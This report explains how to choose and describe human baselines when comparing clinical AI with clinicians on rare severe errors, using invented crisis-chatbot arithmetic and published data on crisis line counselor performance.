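# Choosing human baselines when judging rare catastrophic errors by clinical AI

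## What is being compared, and why rare severe errors are hard to compare

Clinical AI is software that does part of a clinician's work, such as talking with people in suicidal crisis, advising patients how soon they need care, or recommending tests and treatments. Most of its mistakes do little damage, but a few could kill someone. People who build, buy or regulate such a system often want to know whether it is as safe as a clinician, so they compare it with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people. When the errors are severe and rare, the comparison can go wrong as early as the step of counting them.

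The worked examples from here on use an invented health chatbot that holds 1,000,000 conversations a year. In 5,000 of them the person is in a suicidal crisis, and the chatbot makes a severe error in 2% of those 5,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume it makes no severe errors in other conversations. That comes to 100 severe errors a year, or about two a week.

The owner of the service can divide those 100 errors by all 1,000,000 conversations, get 1 in 10,000, and advertise a chatbot that is "99.99% safe". A critic can divide the same 100 errors by the 5,000 crises and report that the chatbot fails in one crisis out of fifty. Both calculations are correct, but they use different denominators, and 995,000 of the conversations in the owner's denominator involved no crisis. If another million people asked the chatbot about rashes, the owner could claim it was 99.995% safe even though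 it handled crises no better.

A careless comparison with people makes this worse. Suppose a telephone line takes only crisis calls, and its counselors make a severe error in 1% of them. The chatbot's severe error rate is a hundred times lower than theirs per conversation, but twice as high per crisis. Skill should be compared per crisis, because the person and the machine then have the same chances to fail. The yearly total still matters because it shows how many people are affected by severe errors, which a rate alone does not.

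### The kinds of error

In this report, a severe error, also called a catastrophic error, is an act or omission by a clinician or an AI that could cause death or permanent or life-threatening harm. For example, telling a man with crushing chest pain to sleep it off is a severe error even if he comes to no harm.

WHO's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) divides errors into commission, doing the wrong thing, and omission, failing to do the right thing. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) gave an example of each to the physicians who graded chatbot answers for *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*. A chatbot commits an error of commission if it recommends isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. It commits an error of omission if it explains how to manage a child's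 fever but leaves out that a baby under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. Graders can easily overlook omissions because every sentence in the answer may be true.

In triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, under-triage means rating a patient's need as less urgent than it is, as when a nurse offers an appointment next week to a woman with a sudden headache that is the worst of her life. Over-triage means rating it as more urgent than it is, as when an AI advises a man with a cold to go to the emergency department.

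Two rates summarize how well a person or a system tells emergencies from non-emergencies. Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies recognized. If 100 callers are having a stroke and the system sends 96 of them to hospital at once, its sensitivity is 96%. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies recognized as such, so a system that keeps 900 of 1,000 callers with a strained back out of the emergency department has a specificity of 90%. A person or a system can raise either rate by letting the other fall. For example, a system that sent every caller to hospital would have perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero.

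Because crises are rare, this trade can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose all 100 severe errors of the example service are missed crises, which gives it a sensitivity of 98%, and suppose its specificity is 99%. The service then recognizes 4,900 crises and raises 9,950 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false even though both rates are high.

### Error, potential harm and actual harm

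Patient-safety workers grade incidents by what happened to the patient. WHO has five degrees of harm: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Harm is severe if the patient needs life-saving or major treatment, has a shorter life expectancy as a result, or suffers major permanent or long-term damage. NCC MERP (2022), a United States council on reporting and preventing medication errors, publishes a finer index for these errors that runs from A to I. The table below applies this index to an invented mistake, in which an AI tells a patient to inject 40 units of insulin when the right dose is 4.

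| Category | Meaning | The insulin dose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | The dosing software has no upper limit |
| B | Error that does not reach the patient | A pharmacist spots the 40 and corrects it |
| C | Error that reaches the patient without harm | The patient injects 40 units after a very large meal and notices nothing |
| D | Patient needs monitoring to confirm there is no harm, or treatment to prevent it | A nurse checks the patient's blood sugar all night, and it stays normal |
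| E | Temporary harm that needs treatment | The patient becomes confused, and a relative gives sugar |
| F | Temporary harm with a new or longer hospital stay | The patient spends two days in hospital |
| G | Permanent harm | Low blood sugar damages the patient's brain |
| H | Patient needs treatment to sustain life | The patient's heart stops, and paramedics restart it |
| I | Death | The patient dies |

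From B to I the AI did exactly the same thing. A pharmacist, a meal or a relative made the difference. By the definition above all eight rows contain a severe error, since a tenfold dose of insulin could kill, while only the last three contain the kind of harm that makes an error severe. (On WHO's scale that harm covers "severe" and "death", along with the "moderate" cases in which the damage is permanent.)

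*Development of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents*, a study of ambulance care, gives the example of a crew that omits an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, for a patient with chest discomfort. The omission counts as a no-harm incident if the patient turns out to have no acute heart problem, but as a harmful one if doctors later diagnose a heart attack whose treatment it delayed. The crew's conduct is equally poor in both cases. Harm can also occur without any error, because, as *Overview of medical errors and adverse events* points out, some injuries from treatment are not preventable. A count of harms is therefore a poor substitute for a count of errors.

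The gap between the number of harms and the number of potentially severe errors widens when a human checks the AI's output. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, whose hospital's AI raised a sepsis alert for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. Protocol then called for intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter, realized that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid and that it might end up in her lungs, and refused the order. A physician gave her a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The case counts as a potentially severe error but not as a harm, and the error count is the better guide to what would happen in a hospital that relied on the alert without a nurse like Hart.

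*Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* notes that WHO's scheme cannot separate an incident that never carried risk from one in which somebody stepped in just in time, whereas NCC MERP's categories can. NCC MERP also specifies that an error of omission always reaches the patient, which rules out category B. For example, if a chatbot fails to ask a despairing person about suicide, there is no faulty order for a pharmacist to stop.

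The danger in comparing people with AI is that the numerators count different things. Hospital incident reports mostly contain events that somebody noticed and wrote down, often because a patient was harmed. Tests of AI count bad answers, whether or not anyone acted on them. Comparing these counts directly makes clinicians look better than they should.

The error rate also depends heavily on how bad an answer must be to count. Physicians working with Draelos and colleagues graded 888 answers from four chatbots of late 2024. Depending on the chatbot, they rated 21.6% to 43.2% of answers "problematic", meaning worse than a board-certified physician would write, but only 5% to 13% "unsafe". Newer models have since replaced those four, so the percentages are out of date, but the gap between the two labels would matter for any model. "Unsafe" also covered anything that could harm a patient, from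 an upset stomach to death. To measure a severe-error rate, graders must also rate how bad the potential harm is, as in NOHARM, a benchmark of AI medical recommendations.

### How average accuracy hides severe errors

Suppose two triage systems advise the same 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have an emergency, and each gives the right advice to 950, or 95%. In all 50 of its mistakes, the first system sends people with colds or sore backs to a family doctor they don't need to see. The second makes 40 mistakes of that kind, but in the other 10 it tells people with a heart attack, a stroke or sepsis to rest at home, so it misses one in five emergencies while the first system misses none.

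If the second system's developers removed half of its needless referrals, its accuracy would rise to 97%. Anyone ranking the two systems by accuracy would then prefer the one that leaves ten patients with emergencies at home.

Accuracy can also fall while care gets safer. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, modelled what AI-assisted triage might do across 10,000 emergency-department visits. On their assumptions, staff would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients but escalate 45 to 120 more patients who did not need it. Total errors would rise, because even the smallest increase in false alarms (45) exceeds the largest reduction in misses (38). Most clinicians would probably still accept this trade-off. These numbers are projections, and Ashour and El-Banna warn that a model's general ability to separate sick from less sick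 patients does not establish that it does better at the cut-off a hospital would use.

It helps when researchers report results for emergencies separately. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) does this for 16 models that assign a probability to each triage category. The best models put 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases in the right category, but that figure doesn't show whether the remaining cases were colds sent to a doctor or strokes left at home. On the narrower task of spotting emergencies early, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.87, which means it would rank a random emergency above a random non-emergency 87% of the time. With a permitted error of 5%, it could decide for or against an emergency for about half of users. A hospital can act on that last result by letting the model decide for those users and asking the others full questions.

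### What AI does in clinics in late 2026, and who checks it

The amount of human review varies widely by task. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes hospital AI that flags deteriorating patients, helps radiologists read mammograms, drafts notes and routes messages, usually with a clinician placed to catch a mistake. Chatbots for patients triage symptoms and answer questions about medicines with no professional present when a decision is made. Published tests are a weak guide to performance in either setting. Handler cites a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data.

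Trials with real patients tend to have a doctor on hand. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which physicians watched every chat. They did not need to stop any conversation under the safety rules fixed in advance, but they stepped in with a correction or an addition in up to six. This result is reassuring about common failures but provides almost no evidence about rare ones, since 98 conversations from the example service would contain, on average, 0.5 crises and 0.01 severe errors.

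Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines in Utah, and the state is phasing out human review of each request. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. In the last phase, clinicians check only a random sample, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them.

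Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events, but in 13 of the renewals under review, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over safety. The relevant rate is 13 divided by the number of renewals the physicians reviewed, not by all requests (which gives 0.6%) or by the number the AI completed (which gives more than 2%).

Agreement rates, like average accuracy, don't distinguish minor errors from severe ones. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 99% agreement on the 1,000 requests that physicians review afterwards in a similar pilot with psychiatric medicines, run by the company Legion. Up to nine disagreements would pass, and the percentage would be the same whether they concerned paperwork or a dangerous drug interaction. In the Doctronic pilot, the state also looks at how risky each disagreement was. After about three months, the Utah Office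 of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the reported cases between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", based on the company's own analysis.

Calling the example service as safe as a clinician requires three choices. The first is the baseline, which could be a trained crisis counselor or whatever help, if any, the person would have found at two in the morning without the chatbot. The second is how to measure errors, including which cases to test, who grades the answers, what counts as severe and what denominator to use for the error rate. The third is what result would permit release. If counselors also made a severe error in 2% of crises, somebody would still have to decide whether an AI that matched them should go on answering 5,000 crises a year.

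## Choosing whose performance the AI must match

The clinician in "as safe as a clinician" could be a trainee at the end of a night shift, a professor of psychiatry, or a team whose members check one another's work. A developer who chooses among these after seeing the test results can usually find one that the AI beats. Evaluators should therefore choose the human baseline before the test, based on what the AI will change for patients.

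### The candidates

The average clinician in the role is the natural baseline when an AI takes over a job. Patients who used to get whichever counselor was free now get the AI, and the average error rate is the risk they faced before. But a few poor performers can raise the average well above most clinicians' error rates. If nine counselors each make a severe error in 1% of crises and a tenth makes one in 16%, their average is 2.5%. An AI that makes a severe error in 2% of crises beats that average but does worse than nine of the ten counselors.

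The minimally competent clinician is the weakest one whom an employer or licensing board still allows to practise. Society already entrusts patients to such clinicians, so refusing an AI that does better can seem inconsistent. However, a weak counselor handles only a small share of the calls, among colleagues who may notice the mistakes, whereas an AI would bring the same error rate to everyone. (The legal standard of care also sets a floor, but it matters more for the conditions of release.)

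The best performers show what people can achieve, which makes them a good target for improvement. But few patients see them, and they are hard to identify when errors are rare. A counselor who makes a severe error in 2.5% of crises has a 60% chance of making none in 20 test cases, so a "best quarter" picked from a short test would consist largely of people who were lucky.

An evaluator can avoid choosing a single level by reporting where the AI falls among all the people tested. Beating the median person and reaching the 99th percentile are then separate claims. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for general cognitive abilities, using a sample that would consist of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For a clinical task, the sample has to come from the profession, because outscoring random adults at handling a suicidal crisis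 would prove little.

A specialist is the right baseline if the AI replaces one, or if the patient would otherwise get a referral. That baseline is too strict for a rash that a family doctor would have treated. Specialists also disagree, so an evaluator has to say whose standard counts. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study in which people marked arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) in recordings with and without AI help. The help raised their average F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, from 0.42 to 0.56 when they were scored against the clinical standard used to train the AI. It brought no benefit when they were scored against a consensus of experts with differing habits.

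Another possible baseline is the whole care process, including its double checks, because patients seldom depend on one person's judgment. When the nurse Adam Hart refused to give fluids after a sepsis alert, the process worked even though one part of it had failed. If a hospital automates a task and also removes the nurse, it should compare the AI with the physician and nurse together. However, this baseline is expensive to measure and differs between hospitals.

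The AI-assisted clinician matters as a baseline because a hospital can often buy software that helps its nurses instead of replacing them. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that researchers too often treat whether AI beats an unaided human as the only question worth asking. They would keep tests of the AI alone for basic screening, use simulated people for quick design work, and require tests with real participants when a system is close to deployment. They also cite Bansal and colleagues' finding that maximizing an AI's own accuracy can make the human-AI team less useful, because people struggle to predict what a complex model will do.

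This baseline changes over time, however. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared clinicians working with and without an AI checker called AI Consult, and its results suggested that those with the checker learned to avoid common mistakes even before it alerted them. An evaluator who measured assisted clinicians in their first week would probably set the baseline too low.

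The last candidate is the care the patient would have received without the AI, which may be delayed care or none. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, proposed a version of this baseline in One Useful Thing's *The Best Available Human Standard* (2023). His test is whether the best AI at hand would do better than the best human who is actually able to help, and he observed that "For many people, the Best Available Human is nobody." He did not think the AI of 2023 could yet do health care well or safely. This baseline includes people who never reach a clinician, but such people leave few records. It also holds the AI to a lower standard where care is worse.

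### One chatbot, several verdicts

The example service's chatbot makes a severe error in 2% of the 5,000 crises it handles each year, or 100 crises. The error rates for people in this example are also invented and are not estimates of how real counselors perform.

Suppose the average counselor makes a severe error in 2.5% of crises and the best quarter of counselors in 1%. If a supervisor listens in on the average counselor's calls and catches 40% of these errors in time, uncaught errors remain in 1.5% of crises.

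A counselor's error can't harm someone who gets no help, so "failure" needs a wider meaning for that group. It means that someone had to act to prevent death or serious harm and nobody did. (The NOHARM benchmark also scores the option of doing nothing.) Suppose 20% of crises without help end in such a failure, and in the rest the crisis passes or a friend steps in.

If only 40% of people in crisis would reach a counselor, and the failure rate is 2.5% for them and 20% for everyone else, then care without the AI would fail in 0.4 × 2.5% + 0.6 × 20% = 13% of crises.

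| Baseline | Failure rate | Failures in 5,000 crises | The chatbot, with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best quarter of counselors | 1% | 50 | Worse by 50 |
| Average counselor with a supervisor | 1.5% | 75 | Worse by 25 |
| Average counselor | 2.5% | 125 | Better by 25 |
| Care otherwise available | 13% | 650 | Better by 550 |
| No help | 20% | 1,000 | Better by 900 |

The chatbot also outperforms the minimally competent counselor, who by definition is no better than average. A psychiatrist's or an AI-assisted counselor's rate could be above or below 2%, so someone would have to measure it.

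A critic would be right that the chatbot fails twice as often as a good counselor, and its owner would be right that it prevents 85% of the failures that would happen without it.

The 13% depends heavily on the failure rate without help, which is the hardest of these numbers to measure. But the chatbot would still do better than the care otherwise available if that rate were 2% instead of 20%, because the break-even point is about 1.7%. A much smaller error could reverse the chatbot's advantage over the average counselor. If counselors actually failed in 1.9% of crises, the chatbot would do worse than they do.

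### Four questions that settle the baseline

An evaluator can usually narrow the list by answering four questions before the test.

1. What does the AI replace, and what does it add to? If a crisis line puts the chatbot on its phones in place of counselors, the baseline is the line as it runs today. If people open the chatbot at home, it adds to whatever help they already had.
2. Who would otherwise act, and in what state? The answer for two in the morning may be a counselor in the tenth hour of a shift, or a two-hour queue. The public seems to grasp this. In King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), a survey of 2,093 adults, 58% trusted a doctor more than AI to predict who was at risk of a stroke, but only 45% did when the doctor was finishing a long, busy shift. These figures measure trust, and the actual effect of fatigue on errors needs its own measurement.
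3. Which checks survive? Suppose the supervisor also follows the chatbot's conversations live and catches 40% of its severe errors. That leaves 60 a year, which beats the 75 of supervised counselors. If the line saves money by dropping the supervisor, the chatbot's 100 errors lose to the same 75.
4. Which patients does the change affect? A poll by the health policy organization KFF (2026) found that 30% of uninsured adults in the United States had used AI for mental health advice in the past year, against 14% of insured adults. These two groups have different alternatives, so one baseline for both would misdescribe at least one of them.

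An evaluation may need more than one baseline. A hospital that uses the same AI to assist nurses by day and replace them at night needs two comparisons, because a good result by day is only weak evidence that the AI is safe at night.

### People drawn away from care and people who had none

An AI that answers health questions serves some people who could have seen a clinician and others who could not. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that 137 million Americans live in areas with an official shortage of mental health professionals. In KFF's poll, 18% of those who had used AI for health information said a major reason was the lack of a regular provider or an appointment, and 19% said it was the cost of care. Among users under 30, 38% gave the lack of a provider or appointment as a major reason.

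Most users have some access to care, though. West Health (2026) surveyed more than 5,500 American adults with Gallup and found that over half of recent users turned to AI before or after seeing a doctor. According to KFF, 58% of those who asked AI about their physical health followed up with a health care provider, while only 42% of those who asked about mental health followed up with a mental health professional.

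Some people use AI instead of seeing a clinician. King's College London found that 15% of British adults had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a family doctor or another NHS service. Among everyone who had used one for health advice, 21% had at some point decided against seeking professional care because of what it told them. Some of them were surely right to stay at home, as King's College London acknowledges. An AI that advises someone with a cold to stay at home is working as it should, but the survey can't show how many people had something serious.

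*How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports two lawsuits against OpenAI that involve the kind of harm people fear. A Florida man alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy, who died after tapering off her medication, alleges that the chatbot gave her dangerous advice. Even if courts uphold these allegations, we can't tell from them how often such harm happens.

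The example service shows why evaluators should analyze the two groups separately. Without the chatbot, 2,000 of its 5,000 people in crisis would have reached a counselor and 3,000 would have had no help. The first group would have suffered 50 failures, assuming average counselors, and the second 600. The chatbot reduces these to 40 and 60, so almost all of its benefit goes to the people who would have had no help.

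Now suppose the local line employs only counselors from the best quarter. With them, the 2,000 people would have suffered 20 failures, but with the chatbot they suffer 40. The total still falls from 620 to 100, so anyone who looked only at the total would miss the 20 additional failures among people the chatbot drew away from better care. If the chatbot instead passed those 2,000 people to the line, and all of them reached it, the total would fall to 80.

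Releasing the AI can also change the baseline. If the city closed its crisis line because the chatbot was free, everyone's only alternative to the chatbot would be getting no help. The chatbot's apparent advantage would then grow from 550 failures prevented to 900, even though the chatbot had not improved. An evaluator should therefore measure the care otherwise available before release and keep using that figure, even if the old service later closes.

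### When "compared with what?" is a fair reply

Defenders of medical AI often respond to its errors by asking what the alternative was. In *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied* (2026), Rowe argues that critics compare AI with an idealized clinician or an expert panel, even though 10–15% of primary care diagnoses are wrong and delays in care cause deaths. Rowe adds that if the possibility of error disqualifies AI, it should also disqualify the existing health system.

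Rowe is right that an error rate alone cannot justify keeping an AI from patients. But Rowe also says that for the one in four who turned to AI because of NHS waiting times, the real comparison is with no access at all. The survey by King's College London does not support that. Its 25% is a share of everyone who had used a chatbot for health advice, including people who also saw a doctor, and a long wait is different from no care. How much a wait matters also depends on the condition, since three weeks matters far more for a person who is planning suicide tonight than for someone with a sore knee.

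Bioethicists had a similar argument in the 1990s over trials of the drug zidovudine (AZT) in poor countries. The philosopher Alex John London recounts it in *Does Research Ethics Rest on a Mistake?* (2022). A long course of the drug, the 076 Protocol, cut the transmission of HIV from mother to child by two-thirds. It cost about $800 per mother and child, up to 600 times what some African countries spent on health per person. Researchers tested a shorter, cheaper course against a placebo. Critics said the women in the placebo group should have received the best known treatment, while defenders replied that the trial took away nothing those women would otherwise have had.

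London separates two questions that both sides had treated as one. The first is whether to look at local care or at the best centers in the world. The second is whether to look at what patients get or at what informed experts say they should get. Combining the answers gives four standards, which the table applies to a town where 40% of people in crisis reach a counselor.

| | What people actually get | What experts say they should get |
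|---|---|---|
| In the town | A counselor for 40%, nobody for 60% | The best help the town could provide and sustain |
| In the world's best centers | The help that patients there receive | The best help known anywhere |

London defends the best help that is attainable and sustainable locally as the standard for comparison. London shows that requiring the best help known anywhere would forbid the search for anything cheaper and slightly less effective. It would even have ruled out the trial that the critics wanted, which compared the short course with the full one, because almost everyone expected the short course to do worse. Accepting whatever help people now get is too permissive, because sometimes a community fails to provide decent care that it could provide, and a trial against no care then takes advantage of the neglect.

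The bioethicist Robert Steel reaches a related position in *International Research Ethics* (2024). Steel concludes that researchers may offer less than the world's best care if participants get appropriate local care by default, the research addresses local health needs, and the weaker comparison is scientifically necessary. One view Steel considers also requires that the project not undercut the local standard of care.

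London and Steel write about duties to people in trials. A company selling a chatbot has a different relationship with its users, but the same reasoning gives a usable test. Comparing the AI with no care is fair unless someone could realistically provide better human care to the people concerned, in which case the AI has to beat that care as well.

A much worse chatbot might fail in 12% of crises, or 600 a year. Its owner could truthfully say that it helps, because the care otherwise available fails in 650. But if the city could use the same money to hire enough counselors to reach 80% of people in crisis, failures would fall to 300. Under a "better than nothing" standard, a poor product would therefore be acceptable. The original chatbot, with its 100 failures, passes the stricter test, since even a phone line that reached everyone would have 125.

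One objection is that a software company cannot staff a country's crisis lines, and withholding a useful chatbot does not add any counselors. This objection is strong when the shortage is outside the company's control and likely to last. It is much weaker when a city or hospital is choosing between a chatbot and counselors, because the money for the AI could pay for people instead. The policy group Texas 2036 makes a related point in *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, which says that if people turn to AI because they can't reach or afford a provider, access needs attention in its own right. Steel answered a similar objection about zidovudine by saying that efforts to lower drug prices and build up health systems could continue alongside work on second-best treatments.

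What counts as attainable is still a matter of judgment. Steel suggests relying on a fair process for setting health priorities or, where none exists, asking what one would have decided. At the least, anyone who compares an AI with no care should state what better human care would cost and why nobody will provide it. A developer also can't use the comparison to excuse defects that are easy to fix, such as a chatbot never giving the number of a working crisis line.

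### Describing the people behind the baseline

Readers need to know who the people in a human baseline were. The main general guidance is the 2025 position paper by Wei and colleagues, *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines*. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) build on it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Citing Wei and colleagues, they list faults such as claims that a model is "above human average" with no account of how expert the humans were, samples too small to give a stable result, and recruitment that favors one kind of participant. They also warn that evaluators sometimes shorten a test for people to save money, which makes the scores harder to compare.

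McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to report the number of human participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Evaluators should also give the human results with their uncertainty, explain how they obtained them, and disclose any important difference between the human and AI tests. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another point of comparison. In an example description of a fictional expert group, McCaslin and colleagues give the participants' fields and years of experience and acknowledge that 13 of the 15 worked in the United States.

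These rules are easy to apply in health care. The owner of the example service might report that 60 volunteers with at least a year's experience each, from three crisis lines, answered 200 written conversations, and that the chatbot answered 2,000. The owner should add that the volunteers may be better than their colleagues, and that counselors who normally hear a caller's voice may do worse in writing.

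One clinician per case is a weak baseline because that person's habits can't be separated from the profession's. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that grade clinical work, recommends that several clinicians rate the same cases independently. It cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists used the same guidelines but had only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The auditor's accuracy therefore depended on which urologist served as the reference.

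Evaluators can use a small human baseline if they limit their claims. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians worked through 200 written cases, with one physician per case. The paper examines how AI advice supports a physician's planning and states that it does not show whether AI outperforms physicians.

Even a large and well-described group may behave differently in a test than at work. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) examined the criteria that clinicians had set for grading answers in a medical benchmark. Of the criteria about clinical facts or decisions, about 86% rested directly on a guideline or similar authority, but clinicians follow guidelines at a much lower rate in practice. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and AI the same instructions and tools, but add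 that such tests cannot replace evaluating the system in the work it will do. An AI that narrowly loses to counselors in a quiet test room might still beat the same counselors at four in the morning, and only measurements from real shifts could show whether it does.

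## Crisis counselors: what is known of their errors and how AI compares

A crisis counselor answers calls, texts or online chats from people in distress, some of whom are thinking of suicide. In the United States the main public service is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centers that grew out of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline in July 2022. Many counselors are not clinicians. Of the 132 counselors in Gould, Lake and colleagues' *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016), 43% were volunteers and only 15% were licensed mental health professionals.

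### The counselor's task

A counselor must first find out whether the person is thinking of suicide and how close they are to acting on it. Under the Lifeline's policy, counselors should consider the person's desire to die, intent, capability to act, and "buffers" such as ties to other people. Desire alone is fairly common and does not signal imminent risk. Risk is imminent when the counselor believes the person is likely to seriously harm themselves soon unless someone acts.

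The counselor then tries to agree with the person on safety steps, such as asking a friend to stay the night or accepting a follow-up call the next day. If nothing milder will keep the person alive, the counselor sends emergency services, with or without the person's consent.

Most severe errors in crisis counseling are probably omissions. A counselor might never ask about suicide, or might end a call without getting help to someone who has begun an attempt. VA OIG's *A Patient's Suicide Following VCL Mismanagement and Deficient Follow-Up Actions* (2023), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes the case of a patient who died within an hour of texting the Veterans Crisis Line. In another case, VA OIG confirmed that the line's staff had not sent emergency help to a veteran who died the same day. The line had no policy for that caller's situation.

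Inspectors investigate such cases because someone died, so their reports can't show how often counselors make errors. Measuring that requires listening to ordinary calls.

### What researchers heard

Mishara and colleagues monitored 2,611 calls to 14 American centers for *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007). They concluded that counselors did not assess suicide risk systematically and that quality varied greatly between centers. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020), a review of 33 studies, gives figures for the 1,431 calls that Mishara's team analyzed. Counselors did not ask 50.5% of callers about suicidal thoughts and fell below minimum standards in 15.6% of calls, for instance by showing no empathy or respect. In four cases the counselor told the caller to go ahead with suicide.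 In two cases the researchers started a rescue themselves because the counselor had not done so for a caller at imminent risk.

In 33 of the monitored calls, an attempt was in progress. The monitors knew of emergency services going to 6 of these callers, and another 8 changed their minds. In the remaining 19 calls (58% of the 33), the monitors observed nothing that reduced the danger. That result is alarming, but it isn't a severe-error rate, because some callers may have hung up before the counselor could learn where they were, and help may have reached others without the monitors' knowledge. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper from the organization that administers 988, adds that counselors started no rescue in ten of the 33 calls. Ten may be closer to the number of severe errors, though 33 calls are too few to establish a reliable rate.

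In the same year, Gould's team published a study of 1,085 suicidal callers. Counselors contacted emergency services for 136 of them, or 12.6%. Among callers who had done something to end their lives just before phoning, the rate was 37.9%.

These studies led the Lifeline to publish its policy on imminent risk. Gould and colleagues then asked counselors at eight centers to fill in a form about every imminent-risk call they took between February and September 2012. The counselors reported 491 such calls, 99 of them with an attempt in progress, and the results looked much better than those of the earlier studies.

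| | Calls with an attempt in progress | Emergency services sent | Danger reduced without them | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishara and colleagues, 2003–04 | 33 | 6 (18%) | 8 (24%) | 19 (58%) |
| Gould and colleagues, 2012 | 99 | 76 (77%) | 10 (10%) | 13 (13%) |

In 11 of the last 13 calls, the counselor had at least taken some milder step, and in the other two the counselor used none of the interventions listed on the form.

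Some of this improvement is probably real, since the network had a new policy and nearly all the counselors had trained in suicide intervention or safety planning. But Mishara's team used outside listeners, while the counselors in 2012 described their own calls, and only those in which they had recognized imminent risk. If a counselor mistook a suicidal caller for a lonely one, the study could not count that error.

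In 2014 two raters from the research organization RAND listened to 241 calls at ten California hotlines. *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* (Acosta, Whitley and colleagues, 2017) reports that counselors asked 69% of callers about current suicidal thoughts, 25% about recent ones and 21% about past attempts, although the Lifeline recommends asking every caller all three questions. The counselors knew that someone might be listening, so they may have asked less often on other days. But 26% of callers brought up suicide themselves, so counselors sometimes learned of a danger without asking.

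The share of callers at risk of suicide ranged from 3% at one center to 57% at another. If counselors at both centers mishandled the same proportion of suicidal callers, the second center would have 19 times as many errors per call. This is one more reason to count errors per crisis rather than per call.

The human baseline also depends on training. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which Lifeline centers introduced a suicide-intervention course at different times and monitors listened to 1,507 calls. The odds that a caller seemed less suicidal by the end of the call were 1.74 times as high with counselors who had taken the course.

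Callers themselves are very positive about crisis lines. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 people who had phoned while suicidal in 2020 or 2021. Almost 98% said the call had helped, and 88% said it had stopped them, a little or a lot, from killing themselves. However, counselors recruited them at the end of the call and did not approach anyone who needed emergency services. The sample also missed people who hung up in despair and anyone who died before the interview. Older research has the same problem. Hoffberg and colleagues rated 80% of the studies in their review at high risk of bias, and many of those studies had excluded the callers at greatest risk, who are most exposed to severe errors.

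### Newer figures

All of these calls predate 988. The most detailed recent quality data come from the Veterans Crisis Line, where staff known as silent monitors grade live or recorded contacts against 48 standards. These can be strict. According to *Veterans Crisis Line* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a counselor has to ask directly about suicide and fails by asking "you aren't thinking of killing yourself, are you?"

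In September 2023, about 20% of graded contacts failed the standard on suicidal plans and intent. In fiscal year 2025, 5% failed, according to GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026). The comparison may exaggerate the progress, because the first figure covers a month in which the line had singled out this standard as a problem and the second covers a year.

A failed standard is often a minor lapse. The line's "critical incidents" are closer to severe errors, because the term covers actions, omissions and technical faults that created a significant risk of harm to a caller. GAO examined 17 of them. In one, a counselor told someone calling about a suicidal veteran to phone 911 separately instead of bringing 911 into the call. But the line reviews a case only when it learns of a death or another incident, and GAO did not choose the 17 in a way that would let it estimate a rate.

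The federal figures for 988 mostly describe capacity. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026) lists the number of contacts, the share that counselors answer and the waiting time as the main measures. In fiscal year 2025 people made about 7.4 million contacts. Counselors answered 89–90% of calls, after about 30 seconds on average, but the answer rate for chats fell as low as 77% in some months. These figures help to establish what care is otherwise available, since a person whose chat goes unanswered gets no counselor. They don't measure what counselors did after answering. In a 2024 survey cited in *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*, 73% of call center directors and crisis system leaders felt that adequate funding for quality monitoring would be "very important" to the success of 988.

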